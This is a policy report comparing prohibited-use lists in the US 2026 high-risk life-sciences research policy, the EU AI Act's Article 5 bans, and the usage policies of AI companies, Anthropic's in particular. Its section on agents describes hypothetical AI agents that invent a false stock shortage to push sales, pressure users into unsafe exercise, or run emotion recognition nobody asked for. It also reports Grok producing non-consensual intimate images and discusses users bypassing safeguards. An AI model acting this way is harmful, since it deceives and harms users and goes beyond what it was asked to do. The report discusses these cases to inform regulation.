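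The agent list was in separate guidance, which officials could revise every two years, while the policy itself had a four-year review. That would have made the list easier to keep up to date than most of the lists in export control. But on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

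### The 2025 pause and the 2026 policy

The executive order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", reviving a term that the 2017 and 2024 policies had avoided. It defined this research by seven outcomes and had no agent list. Experts told *Science* that the wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend such projects.

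The pause stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium by name, so most of the tuberculosis work would not have needed a DURC review, but dropping the agent list also dropped its exclusions. The pause also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to the article.

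The replacement took almost 15 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It keeps a list of seven outcomes that closely follow the effects in the 2012 policy, as the table shows, although it describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, summarises the policy in much the same way as it describes itself.

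| Outcome | 2004 report | 2012 policy | 2024 policy, Category 1 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two entries | Yes |
| Weaker immunity or vaccines | Vaccines only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evading detection | Yes | Yes, with resistance | Yes | Yes, with resistance |
| Easier spread | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two entries | Yes |
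| Different hosts or tissues | Hosts only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More susceptible hosts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recreating an extinct agent | No | Listed agents only | No (in Category 2) | Yes |
| Turning an agent into a weapon | Yes | No | No | No |

The main change is that the policy no longer has an agent test. It applies to any "biological agent", which includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, such as bread mould. Every life-science proposal for federal money now needs an assessment against the list of outcomes. In the earlier example, reviewers could use the agent test to clear 9,700 proposals in seconds each, but now somebody has to consider what each one might produce. For most the answer will be obvious, but the scientist and the university still have to confirm it in writing.

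Some outcomes are also broad when read literally. "Altering the host range" of a virus covers changes that stop it infecting people as well as changes that help it do so. The 2012 policy counted disrupting immunity only when there was no clinical or agricultural justification, but the new wording omits that qualification. Such broad entries caused less trouble when they applied to 15 agents. Now only a further condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", separates harmless projects from dangerous ones.

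One advantage of dropping the agent list is that the policy covers a newly discovered virus from the first day, whereas HHS took months to add H7N9. Recreating horsepox would now meet the outcome for recreating extinct agents. The societal consequences can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the information itself, which was the objection to the horsepox paper. But the policy still depends on federal money. The government says it will need new legislation or regulation to stop privately funded work, so the policy still wouldn't cover the Alberta project.

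### Prohibited research and "potential" cases

The 2012 and 2024 policies sent dangerous research to reviewers, who could approve it. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends "potential" cases to a new independent body, which must confirm that a project does not meet the definition of prohibited research. Scientists therefore need to know what separates ordinary research from potential cases, and potential cases from prohibited research.

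| Wording | What it decides | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial risk" of a listed outcome | Whether the research is prohibited | None |
| "Could potentially result in" a listed outcome | Whether it needs independent review | None for this exact wording, though "has the potential" means a non-trivial likelihood |
| "Could result in significant negative societal consequences" | Both | Examples of harm, but no level of probability |

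The definition of "has the potential" repeats what the 2024 policy said about "reasonably anticipated". Agencies will probably apply it to potential cases, which gives the lower boundary some meaning, but nothing defines the upper boundary. If experts estimate a 5% chance that a project will make a virus resistant to a drug, the project seems to belong with the potential cases. If they estimate a 30% chance, the scientist cannot tell whether the project is eligible for review or banned.

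The definition of societal consequences does little to settle this. The U.S. government defines them as events with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. These help people recognise harm that has happened, but the test is whether research "could" cause such harm, and much research on infectious disease could do so with enough bad luck.

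The policy is also unclear about whether benefits count in deciding what is prohibited. A footnote calls for weighing the development of medical treatments against the negative consequences, and the introduction says the policy will not prohibit essential medical products. But the definition of prohibited research has no exception for benefits, and the ban has no procedure for weighing them. The rules on risk-reduction plans are confusing too. Scientists must write such a plan before potential cases can receive funding, but the policy's definition of the plan excludes any plan for carrying out potential cases.

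A project can also become prohibited after it starts, because the ban covers research that "achieves" a listed outcome as well as research that seeks one. The scientist must then stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Because the penalties are so large and the boundary is so vague, a cautious scientist may choose another subject, and the government's figures on reviewed projects would not include that decision.

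Separating outright bans from cases for review is still a good idea for an agent policy. A provider could ban all help with building a biological weapon, but send a request about drug resistance to a reviewer or a verified-access programme. The two groups need to be defined by a difference in kind, such as the user's stated aim or the type of help requested. If they differ only in how likely a harmful outcome is, users and reviewers will argue about the boundary in the cases that matter most.

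### Computational work

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software and models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent based on the computational results. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

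The 2024 policy didn't require oversight of computational work either, but it encouraged institutions to examine models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. Epstein had also pointed out that the policy's rules for laboratory work covered modified and extinct pathogens, but not new ones designed from scratch, perhaps with AI tools. The 2026 text mentions plans to "create or modify" an agent, which seems intended to close that gap, although the listed outcomes mostly describe changes to existing agents.

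The exemption makes sense for a funder, which can wait until someone asks for money to do the laboratory work. An AI provider has no such later stage, because its agent may search the literature, compare designs and write the plan, which the user can then take to a laboratory the provider will never hear about. A usage policy that copied the exemption would not cover the part of the work an agent is most likely to do.

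### Self-attestation and audits

Before applying for federal money, scientists must decide whether their research falls within either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The university must certify the application, and its committee of at least five experts helps assess any potential case. The funding agency then checks the attestations and passes potential cases to the independent body, which should report within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for an emergency or a matter critical to national security.

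A negative attestation is a statement that the research does not meet the definitions. The independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of these each year. The earlier policies had no such provision for work that nobody had flagged. The 2024 policy allowed officials to examine a sample of projects, but only from those that agencies had already considered for the pandemic category, so officials couldn't tell from the sample how much the agencies had missed.

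Even a small audit can answer the question that Rappert and Gillum's figures left open. If auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen negative attestations and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the negatives are wrong, assuming they can recognise mistakes. If they find 50, the policy is missing much of the research it covers. A provider could likewise have people examine a random sample of the tasks that its agents' filters allowed, though this means reading the work of users who have done nothing suspicious.

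The audit is a weaker deterrent than it may appear, because 25% is a maximum and the body may audit none at all. At the full rate, a scientist who files one false attestation has a one in four chance of being audited, and a one in eight chance of being caught if auditors recognise half of the false attestations they review. The policy relies on heavy penalties to make up for this. A scientist who deliberately files a false attestation can lose five years of federal funding, and new grant terms make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which can allow the government to sue for fraud.

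This arrangement depends on applicants who can be identified and who have jobs and careers to lose. A provider could ask users to attest that they have permission to test a computer system, which would give it clear grounds for closing the account of anyone who lied. But a criminal who loses an account can open another. Attestation is more useful in verified-access programmes, where the provider knows who made the promise.

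### Supporters, critics and the missing guidance

According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy defines the research that poses the greatest risk to national security and adds independent assessment. Independent assessment addresses a longstanding worry that an agency eager to fund a project will underestimate its risks. HHS also welcomed the policy.

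The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that losing this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, accepted that the policy could help bring foreign laboratories up to American standards. But in the United States, he told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*), the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and suggested that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, 虎嗅网 reports.

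Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told *Science* that the ways agencies might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The same text could disappoint both people who wanted a broad ban and people who wanted a narrow one, because the ban's scope depends so much on what an agency takes "substantial risk" to mean.

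The policy left those details to guidance from the funding agencies and set two different deadlines for it. One passage gives the agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, and another gives the heads of departments 180 days. Counting from the date on the document, those deadlines fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027.

NIH has followed the shorter timetable. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on the day of the release, it promises guidance within 120 days and expects the independent review body within 90 days. The notice repeats the definition of prohibited research without explaining "substantial risk". Projects that NIH had flagged as potential cases were to stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place.

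## The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI outright, for private companies as well as public bodies, whereas the American policies on biology research work mainly as conditions on federal funding. It is the leading example of a prohibited-use list in binding law. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators elsewhere were mostly publishing ethics guidelines and recommendations when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

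The article began with eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, and the EU added two more in 2026. The bans apply to the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, but criminal activity never counts as purely personal. The table starts with the original eight bans, as summarised in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

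| Practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
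| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping, from the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work or in education; medical and safety exceptions |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification by police | Only in public places; exceptions for certain searches and threats |
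| Intimate or sexual depictions of a real person | Only realistic ones, made without explicit consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations |

### Manipulation, one element at a time

To show a breach of the manipulation ban, an authority has to establish every element. Someone must have marketed or used an AI system, which is rarely in dispute. The system must have used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. That behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

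An online shop's AI assistant might tell customers that only two pairs of a shoe remain when the warehouse holds hundreds. The claim is false and hurries people into buying, so the technique is probably deceptive. The ban has further requirements, without which it would cover much ordinary sales talk.

The distortion element requires that the claim appreciably impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The shop can reply that the customers wanted the shoes anyway. An authority would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test the Commission borrows from consumer law. If the assistant tailored its messages to each customer, the authority could look at particular individuals instead.

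The prohibition probably does not cover this case because the harm is too small. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts. An unwanted pair of shoes is a small loss, even if many customers are affected. The answer would be different if the assistant used the same trick to sell pensioners a worthless investment.

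Each added element also makes a breach harder to prove. If an authority has an 80% chance of proving each of technique, distortion and harm, and the three are independent, its chance of proving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance usually falls by less than this because the elements overlap, and one internal email may help to prove two of them. But a drafter who adds an element to protect innocent users should still expect some guilty ones to escape. The drafters of Article 5 partly made up for this by putting alternatives inside the elements, such as "the objective, or the effect", which widen the ban.

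### Emotion recognition and its exceptions

Regardless of harm or intent, the EU AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

An employer accused of scoring call-centre staff for cheerfulness could argue that the software measures tiredness, which the Act's recitals treat as a physical state and not an emotion, or that the scores serve safety. But an inspector can examine the software and see where it runs. Evidence for a breach of the manipulation ban is much harder to get, because it must show what customers would otherwise have decided. An employer who qualifies for an exception must still obey data protection and employment law.

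The ban on live biometric identification has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use the technology to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and to find suspects in listed offences. They need a national law that permits it, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and normally advance approval from a court or independent authority. An AI company could attach similar conditions to its own exceptions, such as requiring a named reviewer's approval as well as a stated purpose.

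### Why Article 5 has no catch-all

Article 5 has no catch-all clause forbidding other seriously harmful uses of AI. European law requires provisions that carry heavy penalties to be clear enough for people to foresee which conduct will be penalised. The fines under Article 5 are administrative, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the two newest bans, recognises that member states may also impose penalties of a criminal nature. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with the freedoms of others and bring the highest fines.

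The EU uses a catch-all control for exports of cyber-surveillance tools, but an exporter who falls under it can apply for an authorisation. A shop cannot get an authorisation under the AI Act to manipulate its customers, so a vague ban would leave it to guess what is allowed, at the risk of a fine of up to 7% of its turnover.

An AI company's usage policy can more easily include a catch-all, since the usual penalty is the loss of an account. But unless the danger is urgent, customers need notice before a company cuts off their access under a catch-all, just as they do before it widens a ban.

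### What covers the remainder

Below the bans, the Act has a tier of "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if they manage the risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. The Commission expects most systems that are exempt from a ban to fall into this tier. The tier includes emotion recognition outside work and education, and credit scoring that doesn't amount to social scoring.

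The Act's obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses on the high-risk list, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An emotion-recognition system that falls just outside the ban therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk obligations until December 2027.

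Older laws cover some of the practices that Article 5 doesn't. Consumer law probably covers the shoe shop, because an authority only needs to show that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it causes significant harm. Data protection, equality and liability law also apply to AI systems, whether or not Article 5 bans them.

### How the Commission uses examples

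The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They run to more than 130 pages for eight bans, and much of that is examples of what each ban does and doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique, but one that sometimes makes things up generally doesn't, provided that the company has warned users, installed safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care.

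Many of the European Commission's examples settle only one element of a prohibition. The Commission lists images flashed too briefly to notice as a subliminal technique, but adds that using them breaks the law only if the other conditions are also met. It calls all the examples "merely indicative", and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with any of them. A company therefore can't treat an example as a safe harbour. AI companies write and interpret their own rules, so they can publish examples that decide a whole case and promise to follow those examples.

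### General-purpose systems

The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as specialised ones, and the Commission assigns duties according to who can best prevent the harm. A provider should not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or be used for a prohibited purpose. It should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards and exclude prohibited uses in its terms. A deployer must not use the system for a banned practice or bypass the safeguards. An employer who uses a chatbot to read staff emotions breaches the ban even if the provider's terms don't mention that use.

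The provider may be unable to tell whether the faces in a video belong to employees or to actors in a film. For bans that depend on such a specific setting, the Commission relies mainly on clear terms and instructions, and expects the provider to act once it learns of misuse, for example from a complaint. The provider may check for misuse where it runs the system itself, but must not engage in "general monitoring" of its customers. This limits the provider's ability to judge whole accounts or projects instead of single requests.

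### How the list changes

The Commission must consider every year whether Article 5 needs amending, but it can't make the change itself. It can add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, the procedure it used to update the dual-use export list. Adding a ban requires a new law approved by both the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments.

The 2026 bans came fairly quickly because a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The Record reports that from late December the chatbot Grok generated millions of intimate images of people without their consent, and that the images spread worldwide. By March 2026 both the Council and the Parliament wanted the bill to include a ban. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the law entered into force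 on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the images began to spread. Repairing the intrusion-software control took four years. But banning a practice whose harm causes no scandal, or comes to light when no bill is open to amendment, could take much longer. The original AI Act took more than three years to pass.

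### Separate tests for provider and user

The ban on intimate depictions covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other new ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council wrote separate tests for providers and deployers in each ban.

A provider breaches the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaches the ban if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing the material.

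Euronews (2026) described the political agreement of May 2026 as making developers of large models directly responsible if people use their systems to create such images. The final test is milder, because a provider with adequate safeguards can avoid a breach even if a user bypasses them. The provider must still correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The law's recitals list possible safeguards, including filters, training the model to refuse, and procedures for handling reports. Under the recitals, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so the required standard should rise as safeguards improve, without a change to the text.

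The drafters also anticipated innocent uses. Brightening an existing intimate photograph is not a breach, because it doesn't expose more of the person. The recitals exclude cartoonish images from the prohibition and allow for medical ones. They also protect legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material.

### When an agent chooses the means

The manipulation ban can still apply if the shoe shop told its agent only to increase sales and the agent invented the shortage by itself. The European Commission explains that a system may learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because manipulation earned it better ratings in training. The ban can apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's own aim or only its effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that its provider meant to improve users' health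 pushes them into exercising without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider took no suitable precautions and serious harm was likely.

The Commission makes an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions. It doesn't say how often a behaviour can recur before it stops being incidental. A provider has a good argument for the exception if its agent invents a shortage in one conversation out of 10,000, but a weak one if the agent does so whenever sales are slow. Even without the exception, the prohibition wouldn't cover the shop's agent, because the harm isn't significant enough.

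The emotion-recognition ban is stricter for the user. If an employer asks an agent which staff are likely to resign, and the agent runs recordings of meetings through a tool that scores facial expressions, the employer has probably breached the ban, even though it never asked for emotion recognition. The ban has no intent element, and the Commission treats a deployer as responsible for how it uses a system.

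The new ban on intimate depictions leads to the opposite result. If an advertising agency asks its agent for a more striking campaign and the agent produces a realistic nude image of a real actor, the agency did not use the agent for that purpose. The recitals expressly exclude accidental generation, so only the provider may be liable.

| Ban | User who gave a general instruction | Provider of the agent |
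|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Can breach it, because the effect is enough | Can breach it, unless the behaviour was incidental and precautions were appropriate |
| Emotion recognition at work | Probably breaches it | Should exclude the use in its terms and act on misuse it learns of |
| Intimate depictions | Doesn't breach it without that purpose | Breaches it if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards were inadequate |

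A usage policy that begins "you may not use the agent to" has the same gap as the test for deployers in the last row, because the user may not have chosen the forbidden step. The provider can close this gap by applying the list to the steps the agent chooses itself. It can also require users to stop a task once they notice the agent doing something forbidden. Punishing users for a step they neither requested nor saw would be hard to justify.

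### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce the bans against most companies. The 2026 law made the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These should include the leading AI companies' own agents. Other businesses that use those agents remain under national supervision, so two authorities may examine the same incident.

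On the day the new bans began to apply, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a complaint tool and set out the possible fines. It mentioned no fine or decision under Article 5, although the first eight bans had applied for 22 months by then. Companies may have dropped the banned practices, or the authorities may have barely started enforcing the bans. The second explanation is at least partly true, given the delays in setting up national authorities.

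The Commission instead announced action that day under another law, the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. These requests for information are not findings of wrongdoing. App stores and search engines mostly don't develop or use the apps, so a ban aimed at providers and deployers is a poor way to regulate these companies.

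### Too narrow and too vague

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the rules cover too little of the trade in sexual deepfakes. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. "Gateway" pages showed 22 members' portraits or biographies next to a link to a nudification tool. These pages produce no images themselves, so Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites too. They also want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and they want duties for payment firms and web hosts.

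Their audit came out in October 2026, before the ban applied, so it can't show whether the ban works. The Act already covers part of what they ask for. Article 5 applies to open-source systems too, and a person who uses a downloaded model to make such images can breach the ban as a deployer. But a provider can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it, and the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released it. The gateway pages are a clearer gap, and the Commission can address them only indirectly, through the Digital Services Act.

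Civil-society groups have also worried that the ban would cover too much. In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but insisted that it must not apply to legitimate uses. The final text addresses much of this concern through its consent and realism elements and its purpose test for deployers.

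Companies have a stronger case when they complain that the prohibitions are vague. The Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques, or "significant harm", and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that each case must be assessed individually. In consultations on the Act as a whole, businesses and others asked for more clarification.

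The Commission replies that authorities should read the bans narrowly and can draw on years of consumer-law judgments about misleading practices. With a more precise definition of manipulation, companies would also know exactly which techniques remained legal. These points are fair, but the guidance has come late. The first guidelines were not available in all the EU's official languages until July 2025, almost six months after the bans took effect. For the two new bans, the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after companies had to start complying.

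## What AI companies forbid, and how Anthropic's list has changed

An AI company can change its usage policy at any time, whereas adding a ban to the EU AI Act takes a new law. Companies have chosen quite different lists of forbidden uses. OpenAI, for example, bans political campaigning, which would include using an agent to write honest leaflets for a mayoral candidate. Anthropic permits honest campaign material, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans only misleading political claims made to deceive. The table compares the three companies' policies on this and other uses, as of December 2026.

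| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest political campaigning | Permits it | Bans it | Doesn't mention it |
| Real-money gambling | Doesn't mention it | Bans it | Doesn't mention it |
| Sexually explicit fiction for adults | Bans it | Doesn't mention it | Bans content made for sexual gratification |
| Designing weapons | Bans it in six detailed clauses | Bans it in one line | Doesn't name weapons, but bans help with violence and illegal goods |
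| Tracking a person without consent | Bans it | Bans unauthorised monitoring of private information | Bans it |
| Using outputs to train another model | Requires permission | Bans it for rival models | Doesn't mention it |

A business whose product switches between models has to obey every list that applies, so it may end up following the strictest rule on each subject. If one provider turns a user away, that user can try another.

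### Two counts from 2024

Developers' policies already differed widely in April 2024, when *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the binding use restrictions of 30 developers, 19 of them American, and found 127 distinct forbidden uses. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Weapons and surveillance each appeared in only seven. Anthropic's policy had the most entries, with 69. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had 46 each, and the startup Writer had 14.

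These figures measure wording more than strictness. Klyman counted a use only if a policy referred to it explicitly, in nearly the same words as the category. A developer that banned all illegal activity without mentioning weapons was therefore not counted as prohibiting weapons uses. Similarly, the nine policies with no entry for child abuse presumably didn't permit it.

Another 2024 study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, identified 314 risk categories in 16 company policies and eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. Its taxonomy, called AIR, groups them under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Such totals depend heavily on how researchers count. This study used fewer documents than the first but found more than twice as many categories, partly because it divided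 the risks more finely and included governments' concerns.

Klyman mainly criticized the power of developers, who alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely publish how they enforce their rules. Strict enforcement could also keep out researchers who test models for faults. OpenAI now bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission before anyone tries to bypass a model's safeguards. Both rules would stop criminals looking for weaknesses, but also academics who want to publish them without asking the company first.

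Klyman also distinguished acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what a model does. The distinction is fairly easy to maintain for a chatbot, because the user decides what to do with the text. But an agent may take a forbidden action itself, so a policy for agents has to specify who is responsible for it.

### OpenAI and Google on agents and unlisted harms

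OpenAI's latest usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Its clause on automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" covers transactions, submissions and other steps as well as decisions, in areas that include housing, employment, insurance and medicine. This clause suits agents better than a rule about decisions alone, because an agent can harm someone through a step that nobody would call a decision, such as sending a form. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) banned automated decisions in a similar list of areas, and also banned automated stock trading.

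The new clause applies to steps that materially affect "a person's" interests, which, read literally, could include the user's own. A user who lets an agent submit their own insurance claim without checking it may breach the clause, even though nobody else is at risk.

Most entries in OpenAI's policy are only a few words long, but the ban on using its models to train rival ones is much more detailed. It covers preparing training data, scoring answers and selecting examples. It applies even if the user works for someone else and never trains the resulting model, and it extends to outputs collected for another purpose and reused later. OpenAI explains that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects the company's business, and in 2024 Klyman found developers using their policies against competitors. The drafters thought carefully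 about how people would try to get round this ban. The one-line ban on weapons has none of that detail, though it probably needs less because fewer customers have a legitimate reason to come close to it.

Google's prohibitions fall into four groups: dangerous or illegal activities, attacks on security, sexual or violent or hateful material, and deception. Many of them concern "generating or distributing content", which fits a chatbot better than an agent that changes a setting or moves money. Two clauses apply directly to conduct. One bans tracking people without their consent, and the other bans automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights without human supervision in areas such as employment and health care. The terms of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* make business customers "solely responsible" for supervising their agents and for everything those agents do.

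The companies deal with harms missing from their lists in different ways. OpenAI reserves a general right to withhold access to protect people. Google bans breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Anthropic gives each section a broad heading, such as "Do Not Compromise Privacy or Identity Rights", and introduces the clauses beneath it with "This includes". The heading serves as a general standard with the clauses as specific rules under it, so Anthropic can act on an unlisted harm that plainly falls under the heading.

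Google may also make exceptions for otherwise forbidden uses that have educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the December 2024 rewrite added exceptions of this kind, including for journalism, and introduced no new prohibitions. A journalist who uses an agent to follow a minister's public appearances could argue for an exception, but can't rely on one in advance because Google doesn't have to grant it.

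According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, and after repeated violations it may restrict their access to its AI products or to their whole Google account. Users can appeal. This procedure is fairly cautious, but losing an entire account is a severe penalty, because a user could lose years of email over something that happened in a coding tool.

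In late November 2026, the suspension of a developer's account caused a public backlash. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that Google then changed the terms of Antigravity, its coding agent. A user who breaches those terms now loses access only to Antigravity. Google also clarified that developers may use the agent through supported third-party tools. People will tolerate some vagueness in a rule if they could lose one tool for breaking it, but much less if they could lose their email.

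### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's version history has five texts, dated September 2023, June 2024 (two), September 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had seven groups of prohibited uses, all labelled as types of "content", and seven more bans that applied only to businesses. It covered weapons in a single line. It also banned gambling and sports betting, which the current policy doesn't mention.

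The business bans were broad. They covered all political campaigning and lobbying, and "any law enforcement application" except to help American agencies with office work or with finding missing persons. Businesses also could not automate decisions about credit, jobs or housing.

In June 2024, Anthropic renamed the document the Usage Policy. According to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, the company also listed specific high-risk uses separately, with additional requirements. By 2025 these uses included employment and finance, where businesses using Claude had to disclose that AI was involved and have a human review the output. This resembles the old ban, since a decision that a person has reviewed is no longer fully automated, but an employer can follow it more easily because it describes what to do.

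Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the next version responded to new risks of large-scale abuse and cyberattack created by agents such as Claude Code, which writes and runs software. The company added a section on attacks against computers and networks and published separate guidance for agents. It still permitted work that strengthens security, such as looking for flaws with the system owner's consent.

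After users complained that the blanket ban on campaigning and lobbying also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic narrowed it to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting. It rewrote the law-enforcement rules because their exceptions made it hard to tell which uses it permitted, but said the substance had not changed. It also limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers.

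The table assigns each of the main changes since 2023 to the drafting fault it mainly corrects. Some could fit under more than one.

| Version | Change | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | High-risk uses get their own requirements | Vagueness |
| September 2025 | Much political work becomes permissible | Over-inclusion |
| September 2025 | New section on hacking, with guidance for agents | Ageing |
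| September 2025 | Simpler rules on law enforcement | Vagueness |
| November 2026 | One section on deceptive campaigns | Vagueness and ageing |
| November 2026 | End of the ban on personalised campaign targeting | Over-inclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated news and media content leaves the high-risk list | Over-inclusion |
| November 2026 | Eleven defined high-risk areas replace seven broad ones | Vagueness |
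| November 2026 | Requirements for six kinds of physical action | Ageing |
| November 2026 | Weapons ban names software, components and the arming of drones | Under-inclusion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic may act on suspicion | Under-inclusion, in enforcement |
| November 2026 | A blocked output doesn't by itself show a breach | Over-inclusion, in enforcement |

### Deception and elections in the 2026 version

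Anthropic published the current policy on 8 October 2026 and gave users five weeks' notice before it took effect. *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, with new examples for the longer and more independent work that Claude now does. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that clarifications are not minor in practice, because a customer or a legal department can hold a product team to a rule once the text states it expressly.

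The number of universal sections, which apply to every user, grew from 14 to 15 with the addition of one on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic had found state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already banned this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A marketing firm checking whether it could create fake product reviewers might not have thought to look under "elections".

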